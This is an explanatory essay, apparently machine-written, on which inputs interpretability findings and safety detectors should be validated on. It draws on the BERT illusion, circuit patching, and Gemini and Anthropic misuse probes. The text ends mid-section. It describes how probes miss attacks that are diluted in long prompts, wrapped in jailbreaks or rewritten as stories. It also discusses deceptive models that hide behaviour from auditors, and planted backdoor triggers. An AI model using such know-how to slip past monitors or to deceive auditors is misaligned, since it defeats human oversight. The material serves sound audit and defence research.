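# Choosing the inputs on which interpretability findings are validated for AI safety audits

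## How an explanation of a model is checked against inputs

Interpretability research studies how a neural network computes its outputs by examining its internals. A typical finding says that some part of the network represents a concept, or that a group of parts carries out a task. AI developers and outside auditors hope to base safety claims on such findings, because behavioural tests cover only the prompts that testers thought of. But researchers have to check the findings on inputs too, and a finding that holds on one collection of text can fail on another. It remains an open question which inputs a finding must hold on before an auditor may rely on it.

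### An illusion in BERT

The standard example concerns BERT, a 2018 language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, each the activation of one neuron in the model's final layer. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to work out what individual neurons represent by listing the sentences that activated each one most strongly. When the sentences came from Quora, the top ones for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so it looked like a neuron for song titles. When they came from Wikipedia, the same neuron responded most to dated historical events, such as a football club's stadium talks in June 2006 and an RAF pilot ramming a bomber in September 1940. When they came from novels, it responded most to characters pulling a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie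 from a coat.

To see how common this was, the team ran 624,712 sentences through the model from four corpora (the Quora questions, a question-answering set built from Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia and a collection of online novels). They chose 25 neurons at random and took the ten sentences that activated each most. For comparison, they did the same with 33 random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 neurons, and drew 29 sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators read each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random, and noted any property the sentences shared. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Each neuron showed an average of about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

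The result for random directions is the most damaging. An arbitrary mixture of neurons has no particular reason to represent a concept, yet annotators described these mixtures as readily as they described real neurons. The samples are small (between five and eight neurons per corpus in the published counts), and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), which reviews the experiment, notes that the paper reports no confidence intervals. These limitations would matter for a claim that neurons do slightly better or worse than random directions, but they hardly matter for a gap as large as the one between 82% and 14%.

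Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to geometry. Each sentence can be treated as a point in a 768-dimensional space, and the four corpora fill regions so separate that a simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from. The sentences that activate most strongly along a direction lie at the edge of a corpus's region, and these edges are in different places, so the pattern changes with the corpus. A pattern appears within each corpus because the ten sentences at an edge tend to be neighbours, and nearby sentences resemble each other in topic or form. The team tested this by comparing the similarities among the top sentences with the similarities between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours. The two sets overlapped more where annotators had seen a pattern (a mean score of 0.026) than where they had not (0.010). The difference is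 clear when the corpora are pooled, but it does not reach the usual 5% significance threshold in two of the four when each is tested separately. Annotators also added some error, as the most generous reported nearly three times as many patterns per direction as the strictest.

Some directions in BERT keep their meaning across corpora, but fewer than any single corpus suggests. The team sorted sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within one corpus, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four corpora for 1.9% of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, but an investigator who used only one corpus would have been wrong about most of the relationships found there.

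A further explanation concerns the method more than the text. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes the mistake to the habit of inspecting only highly activating inputs. The top ten sentences can show that the strongest activations occur on song titles, but not whether other sentences about songs activate the neuron at all. More Quora questions might not have exposed the mistake either, since the song-title explanation might well have predicted those correctly. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what a science of AI would require, distinguishes predictions about unseen data, which test whether a theory is accurate, from predictions in a context that nobody had considered, which test its scope. The explanation of neuron 221 failed the test of scope. Researchers have since examined the same question for the circuits and features of newer models, using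 tools that go well beyond reading lists of sentences.

### The tools and their checks

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own vector of activations. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in a network's activations that they take to stand for one concept each.

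According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, a feature's activation should predict the presence of the concept, and changing the feature should change the behaviour connected with that concept. Lists of the sentences that activate a feature most strongly are evidence only about prediction. To test whether the feature has a causal role in the model, researchers switch it off and see whether the concept disappears from the model's responses (necessity), or switch it on alone and see whether the behaviour appears (sufficiency). They also check for effects on unrelated behaviour, because a feature that affects all behaviour does not explain any specific one.

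A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a short list of active features. An encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer vector *z*, most of whose entries are zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* from *z*. Training minimises

E[ ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁ ],

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance. The E stands for an average over activations from a large corpus. So a choice of inputs enters before any checking starts: a feature that would help only on text unlike the corpus earns nothing in training.

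To check the result, researchers put the reconstruction *ĥ* back into the model in place of *h* and measure how much of the model's performance remains. On the usual scale, 1 means the model predicts text as well as before, and 0 means it does no better than if the activations had been blanked out. This score is again an average over some text. Researchers can also retrain the autoencoder from a different random starting point, and Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features reappear. Naming the features is a separate step that still relies heavily on strongly activating examples. *NeuronScope* (2026), an automated tool that describes individual neurons, takes such examples from two corpora, one of chat logs and one of web text. Using two corpora is better than using one, but the lesson of BERT still applies to any text that resembles neither.

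A transcoder is a second network that imitates one layer's computation using a small number of active features. It learns to predict the layer's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder only redescribes activations at a single point. Researchers have extended the idea across all layers at once and used the result to build a replacement model, a copy of the original in which the imitations replace the corresponding layers. The survey reports that such a copy reproduces the original's activations exactly on the prompt under study when attention patterns (which tokens draw information from which) are held fixed and correction terms are added. Without those aids, the copy of an 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only about 50% of prompts from a public text collection. The corrections are computed only for the prompt under study, so an auditor can infer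 nothing about other prompts from the exact match.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers take to carry out a given task. The basic experiment is activation patching. Take a set of components *S* and an input *x*, run the model normally, then run it again with the activations of *S* replaced by other values, and record the change in some score *M*, such as the model's preference for the right answer:

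effect of *S* on *x* = *M*(normal run) − *M*(run with *S* replaced).

A circuit is necessary if replacing it ruins the model's answer, and sufficient if the answer survives when researchers replace everything else. Few small circuits meet both conditions. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a model's behaviour. Some of the rest may come from components that handle unusual cases, which are the cases that matter in a safety audit.

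A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property, such as deception. They fit it on labelled examples and test it on others that they held back. They report the results as a false positive rate (the share of harmless cases flagged), a false negative rate (the share of harmful cases missed), or an AUROC (the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing gives 50%). A good score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have picked up something else that accompanied the property in the labelled examples.

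### Validation inputs and replacement values

Patching requires two choices of input, which are easily confused. Suppose researchers propose a circuit for naming capital cities and test it on prompts such as "The capital of France is". The validation distribution is the population of inputs from which they draw these prompts. When they switch off part of the network, they replace its activation with zeros, an average activation, or the activation that the same component has on another prompt, such as "The capital of Italy is". The reference distribution is the population from which they draw the replacement values.

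The result of a validation test can depend on the reference distribution, from which replacement values are drawn, even when the validation prompts stay the same. For example, a component might only signal, on every prompt about capitals, that the answer should be a city. If the replacement values come from other prompts about capitals, the signal and the answer stay the same, and the component appears irrelevant. If they come from arbitrary web text, the signal disappears, the answer gets worse, and the component appears essential. Both results are correct, because the first experiment tests what makes the model say Paris rather than Rome, and the second tests what makes it name a city at all. In an audit, a component that marks requests as dangerous would likewise go unnoticed if every replacement value came from another dangerous request. A report that a circuit passed therefore means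 little unless it states both the prompt distribution and the reference distribution.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, similarly break measures of faithfulness into parts. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the model's computation. They study a simpler kind of explanation, which identifies the parts of an input that mattered for an output. They describe each measure as a distribution of comparisons, a rule for scoring each comparison, and a rule for combining the scores. Because they hold the explained input fixed, their distribution of comparisons is closer to the reference distribution than to the validation distribution. They show that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of measure partly determines which explanation ranks higher.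 Most of the measures combine scores by taking the mean, but the framework does not require this. It requires that a better score on one comparison never lower the total, and taking the minimum also meets that condition.

### Average and worst-case faithfulness

Let *d*(*x*) be the gap between model and explanation on input *x*, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for a complete failure. The average gap over a validation distribution *D* is the expected value of *d*(*x*) when *x* is drawn from *D*. The worst gap over a set of inputs *A* is the largest value of *d*(*x*) for *x* in *A*.

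Most papers check explanations by averaging over inputs, and they specify those inputs with some care. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) defines faithfulness, for explanations that can simulate a model's output, as how well they approximate it over a set of inputs of interest. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) note that their measures depend on the data a model meets at test time, and that models easily go wrong on kinds of inputs that are rare in training data but come up in practice. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), a parameter σ sets the distribution of inputs. At σ = 0 every possible input has equal weight, and as σ grows the weight concentrates around the input being explained. The same formula therefore measures faithfulness across all possible inputs when σ is 0 and faithfulness near a single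 input when σ is large.

A good score on a narrow set of inputs is very weak evidence that an explanation is correct. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) observes that a circuit can agree with the full model on one input and still compute a vastly different function, just as two different curves can cross at a point. Adding components to the circuit can worsen the match on that input while bringing the circuit as a whole closer to the model. The paper therefore defines a circuit's unfaithfulness by its deviation from the model over the whole region of inputs that makes up the task.

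A broad average has a weakness of its own. Suppose the gap is 0.01 on 99.9% of inputs and 1 on the remaining 0.1%. The average is

0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.01099,

or about 0.011. Had the explanation been equally good everywhere, the average would have been 0.010. No one reading the first number would suspect that the explanation fails completely on one input in a thousand, and a service that handles a million requests a day would meet a thousand such inputs daily. The worst gap over the same inputs is 1. Drawing a test set at random does not reliably help. A sample of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none of the bad ones, and it takes about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one.

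Averages of patching effects can also mislead because positive and negative effects cancel. A component that raises the score on half of the prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the other half has an average effect of zero. One remedy in the survey by Barez and colleagues is to also report coverage, the share of prompts on which the size of the effect exceeds a stated threshold. This would reveal the component whose effects cancel, but a failure on 0.1% of prompts would still leave coverage at 99.9%.

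The main reason not to always report the worst gap is that nobody can compute it for a large language model over any interesting set of inputs. Testing gives only a lower bound, the largest gap found so far. The worst gap also depends on the set of inputs at least as much as an average depends on its distribution. Over all possible strings of text, including gibberish, almost any explanation of a large model will presumably fail somewhere, and that failure may have no bearing on safety. A worst-case figure becomes useful once someone has specified which inputs count and searched hard among them.

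### Claims of presence, absence and detection

How much this matters to an auditor depends on the claim being checked. The least demanding claim is that a mechanism is present, for example that a model has a circuit that makes it refuse certain requests. Interventions on a stated set of prompts can support such a claim for those prompts, and a small average gap over them is relevant evidence. Failures on other prompts limit the claim but don't refute it. Such a claim can still be wrong, because several explanations may fit the same experiments. Barez and colleagues describe work on networks that were tiny by today's standards and trained on simple algebraic operations. One team published an account of the learned algorithm, a second called it incomplete and proposed another, and a third then found both incomplete.

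A claim that a dangerous mechanism is absent needs much more evidence, because it covers every component and every input that might trigger the mechanism. In the survey's example, an audit examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception, but one could exist in the other 70%. Checking the thousand features with the most suspicious descriptions also leaves gaps, because a feature with a harmless description can contribute to deception. If auditors search a replacement model, a mechanism missing from it may still exist in the original. The survey recommends that auditors report finding no deception circuit among the components they examined, and name those components, rather than claim that none exists.

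The choice of inputs can undermine a claim that a mechanism is absent as much as the choice of components can. If the 0.1% of inputs in the figures above are those on which a dangerous mechanism runs, an explanation that omits the mechanism would still have an average gap of only 0.011. A low average over ordinary text is therefore almost no evidence that the mechanism is absent. The relevant measure is the largest gap over a set of inputs that includes the conditions that trigger the mechanism, but an auditor who does not know those conditions cannot be sure the set includes them.

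A third sort of claim is that a detector, usually a probe or an alarm on certain features, will catch dangerous behaviour when it occurs. The detector can rely on a correlate of the behaviour, without a full account of the mechanism, as long as the correlate stays reliable in use. Auditors measure the false positive rate on harmless cases and the false negative rate on harmful ones. A single accuracy figure for both groups can hide missed harms, because if one case in a thousand is harmful, a detector that never fires is right 99.9% of the time. Auditors therefore need harmful examples that resemble the harm they fear, which are much harder to obtain than ordinary text.

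Detectors also keep running after the audit ends, on inputs that nobody chose. Barez and colleagues warn that such tools can fail silently when the inputs change. If a feature no longer tracks its concept, the detector stops flagging cases without reporting an error, which looks the same as a period in which nothing dangerous happened.

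## The case for inputs like those of ordinary use

A detector in service has to work on whatever users send. On one view, an auditor should therefore check an explanation first on a sample of those inputs, and treat other kinds of input as further tests. The simplest argument for this is that the auditor has to explain the model's behaviour in service. A circuit that predicts a model's answers to puzzles written for a research paper, but not its answers to customers, does not help an auditor who must vouch for the answers customers get. Ordinary inputs are also already in the developer's logs, so nobody has to guess what they look like.

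### Natural and artificial stimuli in vision science

Neuroscientists had a similar dispute in 2005. They had learned most of what they knew about the early visual system from experiments with simple patterns, such as bars and gratings. Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, argued that natural stimuli were vital because the aim is to understand how neural circuits process what an animal meets in its environment. In the same issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, defended artificial stimuli. The parts of a natural image are correlated, so when a neuron responds to the image, it is hard to tell which part caused the response. An experimenter who designs the image can control what it contains. Rust and Movshon listed five additions to the standard model of neurons in the primary visual cortex, including mechanisms that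 adjust a neuron's sensitivity to brightness and contrast, and noted that researchers had found all five with artificial stimuli.

The two sides disagreed about how to build models more than about how to test them. Rust and Movshon accepted that natural scenes would always be the standard for testing a model. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005), a review that Dan and Rust co-wrote, set the goal of predicting responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones. Later work gives artificial stimuli much the same role. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* uses them to expose the limits of simple models and to tune more general ones. In *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, white noise revealed a best spatial scale for modelling how the cells respond to local contrast. A natural movie did not, probably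 because natural scenes contain little fine detail, so smoothing it away hardly changes the model's predictions.

For language models, the equivalent would be to find a circuit with hand-built prompts and then test it on real traffic. The BERT experiment gives some support to both steps. Similarities among natural sentences produced the illusion, which is the kind of problem that worried Rust and Movshon, and exposing it required other natural text.

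### Internal states that never occur in use

Another argument for ordinary inputs concerns what happens inside the model during a test. When researchers patch a component, they combine activations from two runs, and the combination may be a state that no prompt would ever produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with a two-dimensional example. Suppose that a model's natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius *r*. Take one activation at the right-hand edge, (*r*, 0), and another at the top, (0, *r*). A patch that keeps the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other gives (*r*, *r*), whose distance from the centre is

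√(*r*² + *r*²) ≈ 1.41*r*.

The patched state lies well outside the disc, although both of its sources were natural. This can happen with almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. The team also tested three common methods, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and found that each produced states measurably different from the model's natural ones.

Such a difference is often harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation *h* by a matrix *W*, then any displacement *v* for which *Wv* = 0 leaves the result unchanged, because *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*. Other displacements can activate a pathway that is dormant in normal use. The model may then give the answer the researchers predicted through that pathway, and they would count this as confirmation of their circuit. Grant and colleagues built small synthetic networks in which this happens, which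 shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is in large models. As *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows the true mechanism of a real network well enough to say which interventions succeeded for the right reason.

An auditor can reduce the risk by comparing patched states with the activations that real traffic produces. Grant and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural states when training one intervention method. In a language model with seven billion parameters, the penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without reducing the method's accuracy. But using ordinary prompts is not enough to solve the problem, since two ordinary activations can combine into an unnatural one. The argument also applies less to strange prompts than to strange patches, because if a user can type a prompt, the state it produces can occur in service.

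### False alarms on harmless traffic

For detectors, the case for ordinary inputs is mostly practical. Almost all traffic is harmless, so even a low false positive rate produces a great many alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a service receives 10 million harmless prompts and its detector flags 0.7% of them. That makes

10,000,000 × 0.007 = 70,000 false alarms.

Suppose also that the same traffic contains 1,000 attacks and the detector catches 900. The share of alarms that are real is

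900 / (900 + 70,000) ≈ 1.3%.

Catching all 1,000 attacks would raise the share of alarms that are real attacks only to 1.4%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05%, while still catching 900 attacks, would leave 5,000 false alarms and raise the share to about 15%. A developer that cannot get the false positive rate that low may have to switch the detector off or ignore most of its alarms, however well it recognises attacks.

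Anthropic's experience suggests that this is a real constraint. Its Constitutional Classifiers are models that screen conversations for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which limited its viability. The new system, which combines probes with separate classifiers, flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a shadow deployment, where it did not affect the replies. Some of these refusals and flags were presumably justified, so both rates are upper limits on false alarms. For several intermediate versions, the team used ordinary conversations to decide how strict the classifier could be. They set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations,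 and then had people attack the system.

However, the false alarm rate that matters is the one for the system's final action. In one of these versions, a lightweight classifier passed about 10% of traffic to one that used more compute, instead of refusing it. A 10% false alarm rate would be far too high for a detector that blocked users by itself, but it is tolerable for one that only triggers a second check. An auditor therefore needs to know what happens after an alarm before deciding what rate is acceptable.

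### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed probes that Google has since deployed. False alarms are hard to avoid in this domain because malicious requests closely resemble defensive security work and somewhat resemble ordinary programming. Each probe reads the activations from a single layer halfway through the model as the model processes a prompt.

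The team used different data for training, for choosing thresholds and for testing. It trained the probes on short attacks, short harmless prompts and multi-turn attacks, and on harmless conversations about security that look like attacks, which the study calls hard negatives. The mixture was small: a breakdown of the training set lists 3,175 examples, only 41 of them multi-turn attacks. To choose thresholds, the team used just two kinds of data, short attacks and short harmless prompts. It tested the probes on new examples of all the kinds used in training and on four kinds that it had used for neither purpose:

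- harmless prompts of great length, averaging over 900,000 tokens
- attacks hidden in similarly long prompts
- attacks combined with known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards
- attacks that another model had rewritten as stories to slip past the detector, which the study calls adaptive red teaming.

Even the ordinary traffic differed between stages. The harmless training traffic came from one Google product, and the validation and test traffic came from another. The validation prompts excluded programming, while the test prompts were all about it. These differences made the test stricter than a random split of a single dataset, in which the test examples would resemble the training examples.

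To set a threshold, the team minimised a weighted average of error rates. The stated weights are 50 for false alarms on general harmless traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. As the threshold data contained no hard negatives, the quantity to minimise was

(50 × false positive rate on short harmless prompts + 5 × false negative rate on short attacks) / 55.

One extra percentage point of false alarms therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. This weighting puts the argument from base rates into numbers. The team also used the same data to select probes, training each design from 100 random starting points and keeping the probe with the lowest validation error. For one design, the selected probe did slightly worse on the test data than the median one. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might improve the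 selection.

The study also combines each detector's test results into one score, but the separate error rates are a safer guide because the published scores do not follow from the stated weights. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team also prompted to act as a detector, the published error rates and stated weights give about 3.1%, but the study reports 2.04%. Giving missed attacks a weight of 2, instead of the stated 5, reproduces that figure and the other scores checked.

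The table compares four of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first four rows show the percentage of harmless prompts flagged, and the last five show the percentage of attacks missed.

| Test inputs | Mean linear probe | Attention probe | Attention probe, long-context training | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, short | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless, short, about security | 11.4 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
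| Harmless, multi-turn, about security | 8.2 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| Harmless, long | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Attacks, short | 13.7 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks, long | 99.1 | 87.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks, multi-turn | 63.3 | 35.9 | 29.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks from adaptive red teaming | 47.6 | 43.4 | 35.5 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

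A probe's results on short prompts can be a poor guide to its results on long ones. The mean linear probe missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts but 99.1% of those in long prompts. It averages its scores across all tokens, so harmless text dilutes an attack. In a hypothetical example, 100 malicious tokens score +10 each, every other token scores −1, and a positive average triggers an alarm. The average is +4.5 in a prompt of 200 tokens but about −0.999 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, which is almost the same as with no attack at all.

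The probe the team selected for further experiments avoids this dilution. It computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so a short malicious passage can trigger it regardless of the surrounding text. Although its training data contained no long prompts, it missed only 3.0% of long attacks. It missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, while the mean linear probe missed 70.5%.

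Taking a maximum produces more false positives on longer harmless prompts, because they offer more chances for some passage to score highly by accident. One design that kept only the highest-scoring tokens missed no long attacks, but it flagged 82.1% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.1% of short ones. A developer that had tested only short traffic would have seen a tolerable rate, and would then have blocked most of the programmers who pasted in a large codebase. This is perhaps the study's best evidence for testing on ordinary inputs, because the failure doesn't involve attackers and appears only when the test includes prompts as long as those users really send.

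Including long prompts in training also reduced the attention probe's misses on long attacks, from 87.9% to 1.3%, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts because the activations no longer fitted into the memory of the team's processors. The selected probe achieved similar results without that cost. So a developer does not need to train on every kind of ordinary input, as long as it tests on them. The team needed the long test prompts to find out which of the cheaper designs worked.

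The choice of weights also had a large effect. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it after finding extremely high miss rates. With the lower weight, the selected design flagged 0.2% of short harmless prompts instead of 0.7%, or about 21,000 false alarms instead of 70,000 on the illustrative 10 million prompts. But it missed 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%, and 69.6% of the adaptive red-teaming attacks instead of 42.5%. A developer can use ordinary traffic to estimate how many false alarms each threshold will cause, but has to decide on other grounds how many missed attacks are acceptable in exchange.

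### Different kinds of ordinary use

Critics can object that "ordinary use" is not one distribution. For the selected probe, the false positive rate is 0.7% on short harmless prompts, 1.2% on long ones, 6.7% on short questions about security and 11.5% on longer conversations about it. Honest users send all of these. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a wider gap for Anthropic's original system. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a set of much harder questions. A chemist with advanced questions would thus have been wrongly flagged far more often than an average over all traffic suggests. Larger classifiers generally had lower rates on such questions, so the problem may shrink, but it would still affect the same group of users.

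The overall rate also depends on who uses the service. If 1% of harmless prompts are short security questions and the rest are general, the selected probe's rates give

0.99 × 0.7% + 0.01 × 6.7% = 0.76%.

In a product for software companies where the share is 30%, the same calculation gives 2.5%. These shares are invented, but the result would depend on the share in real products too. The same probe could be usable in one product and a nuisance in another, so a developer must check how the traffic differs before applying an average from one to the other.

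Defenders of the ordinary-use view can accept all this. If ordinary use consists of several populations, the auditor should sample each one and report its false positive rate and share of the traffic. The overall average then predicts how many false alarms the staff must handle, and the separate rates show which users will be wrongly flagged most often. This takes more work than drawing one random sample, but it is feasible because the developer can look up who uses its products and roughly what they ask. The reply seems right to me for known groups, but it is weaker for groups that nobody has thought to separate and for uses that begin after the audit.

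Each population also needs a sample large enough to estimate its rate reliably. The study lists 33,132 short harmless test prompts, which is ample, but only 812 long ones. The attention probe flagged none of the 812, though a true rate of 0.37% would give that result about one time in twenty, and would produce 37,000 false alarms on 10 million such prompts. There seem to be only 61 multi-turn security conversations, since all the published rates for them are multiples of 1/61. Seven alarms in 61 conversations are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 22%. To confirm a rate below 0.05%, an auditor would need about 6,000 harmless prompts from the relevant population with no alarms.

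Some of these inputs also only imitated ordinary use. Kramár and colleagues made the long harmless prompts by adding whole code repositories before or after real programming questions. Real users may paste in other kinds of long documents, such as contracts or chat histories, and the 1.2% rate may not hold for those.

Better samples of harmless traffic would not reveal the miss rate, because a random sample contains too few attacks to measure it. The team had to collect or construct attacks for its tests, and the results varied far more across these attacks than across the harmless prompts. The selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks with known jailbreaks but 42.5% of the adaptive red-teaming attacks. These misses matter even if such attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, since an attacker who finds one that works can send it again. The probes also process only what users send, so these error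 rates do not cover harmful actions that a model takes during a long run as an agent.

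## The case for adversarial inputs

The Gemini probes missed far more attacks after another model rewrote the attacks to avoid detection. Human attackers also search for inputs that work, so some researchers argue that a safety claim has to hold on the worst inputs anyone can find, even if those inputs are rare in ordinary traffic.

How much adversarial inputs matter depends on the stakes. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) say that good average performance is the goal in settings where no single action is catastrophic. If one action can be catastrophic, developers have to avoid the worst failures. A wrong refusal is an example of the first case, and helping with a weapon is an example of the second.

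### Hidden behaviour and fixed datasets

The model itself can also be the adversary. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes a system that performs well on its training data but behaves unacceptably on some input after deployment. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger (2022) applies this concern to interpretability. He distinguishes best-case transparency, which means picking a part of a model and understanding it, from worst-case transparency, which means finding out whether a property exists anywhere in the model. He worries most about a deceptive model, which understands how its training works and behaves well to get through it. Such a model might misbehave only in situations that auditors find very hard to simulate.

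Hubinger's worst case covers all the parts of a model rather than all its inputs. An auditor who could read every part reliably would not need the triggering input. Current tools don't allow this, because researchers fit them, label their features and test them by running the model on text. Searching for inputs on which an explanation fails is a partial substitute, and it works better against flaws than against deception. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports Olah's similar view that auditing a system before release can help a good deal, as long as the system isn't trying to deceive the auditor's tools.

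Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that a tool that analyses a model through a fixed dataset can reveal only how the model handles features in that dataset. Someone who has the dataset could often learn as much by looking at the model's answers. To test such tools, the team planted 12 hidden rules in an image classifier, one of which made it label photographs containing a fork as cicadas. They then gave pictures containing the triggers to 16 tools that highlight the important parts of an image. Most of the tools struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating the trigger. The right input is therefore necessary for such tools but far from sufficient.

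Tools that construct inputs from scratch did better at revealing the hidden rules, though Casper and colleagues still saw much room for improvement. Natural examples can still be more useful for helping people predict how a neuron will respond, according to the survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022). Constructed inputs are therefore better for finding failures than for describing normal behaviour.

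By 2024, the argument had become part of a broader criticism of safety testing. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that developers train models to suppress bad behaviour in simple, well-known contexts, with little evidence that the improvement carries over to complex ones. ChatGPT, for example, showed little stereotyping in simple tests but a great deal when asked to adopt a persona. The review also warns that attackers can exploit capabilities that developers do not know about, and says that interpretability techniques lack robustness and scalability. More capable models will not necessarily solve the problem, because even systems with superhuman skill in a narrow domain are highly vulnerable to attack, and worst-case performance may continue to lag behind average performance, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine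 Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI.

### The worst inputs for three circuits

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) applied this thinking to three published circuits in small language models. Two are in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model. One of these completes sentences such as "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", where the answer is Tiffany. The other completes phrases such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a two-digit number above 94. The third circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation.

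The team replaced whatever flowed through connections outside the circuit with values from another prompt, as in activation patching. For each task they took 1,000 test prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts, and ran all one million combinations. They then looked at the largest gaps between the circuit and the full model, as well as the average. To measure the gap, they used the KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities for the next token:

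Σ *p*(*t*) ln( *p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*) ),

where *p*(*t*) is the full model's probability for token *t*, *q*(*t*) is the circuit's, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero when the two agree. If the full model is nearly certain of a name, a divergence of 0.6 means that the circuit gives that name a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 7 means about 0.1%.

The original studies of these circuits used matched replacement prompts. For the sentences about gifts, the replacement prompts kept the place and the gift from the test prompt and changed only the names. The table shows the results for matched replacements.

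| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Function documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Years | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The inputs on which the name circuit failed look ordinary. In the listed case where the circuit matches the full model least, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The full model predicts Stephen, but the circuit predicts Jacob and assigns that name nearly 700 times the probability of its next prediction. Eight of the ten worst matched cases involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring. The team suspects that components outside the circuit are inactive in most sentences and become active when the gift is romantic. But the other two cases involve basketballs, and the data contain only eight gifts, so this is at best part of the explanation.

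The year circuit was fairly robust. Even in its ten worst matched cases, its top answer was always a later year than the one in the prompt. Worst-case testing can therefore distinguish such a circuit from a fragile one.

The main experiment mixed test and replacement prompts freely, so the place and the gift could change too. The justification is that the published account of the name circuit doesn't depend on either, so changing them should make no difference if the account is complete. Seven of the ten worst cases for the documentation circuit used the same replacement prompt, which had a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit answered "file", although the function in the test prompt had no such parameter. Some information about the answer evidently travels outside the circuit. But the replacement prompt caused these failures, so they don't show that an attacker could cause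 them by choosing a test prompt.

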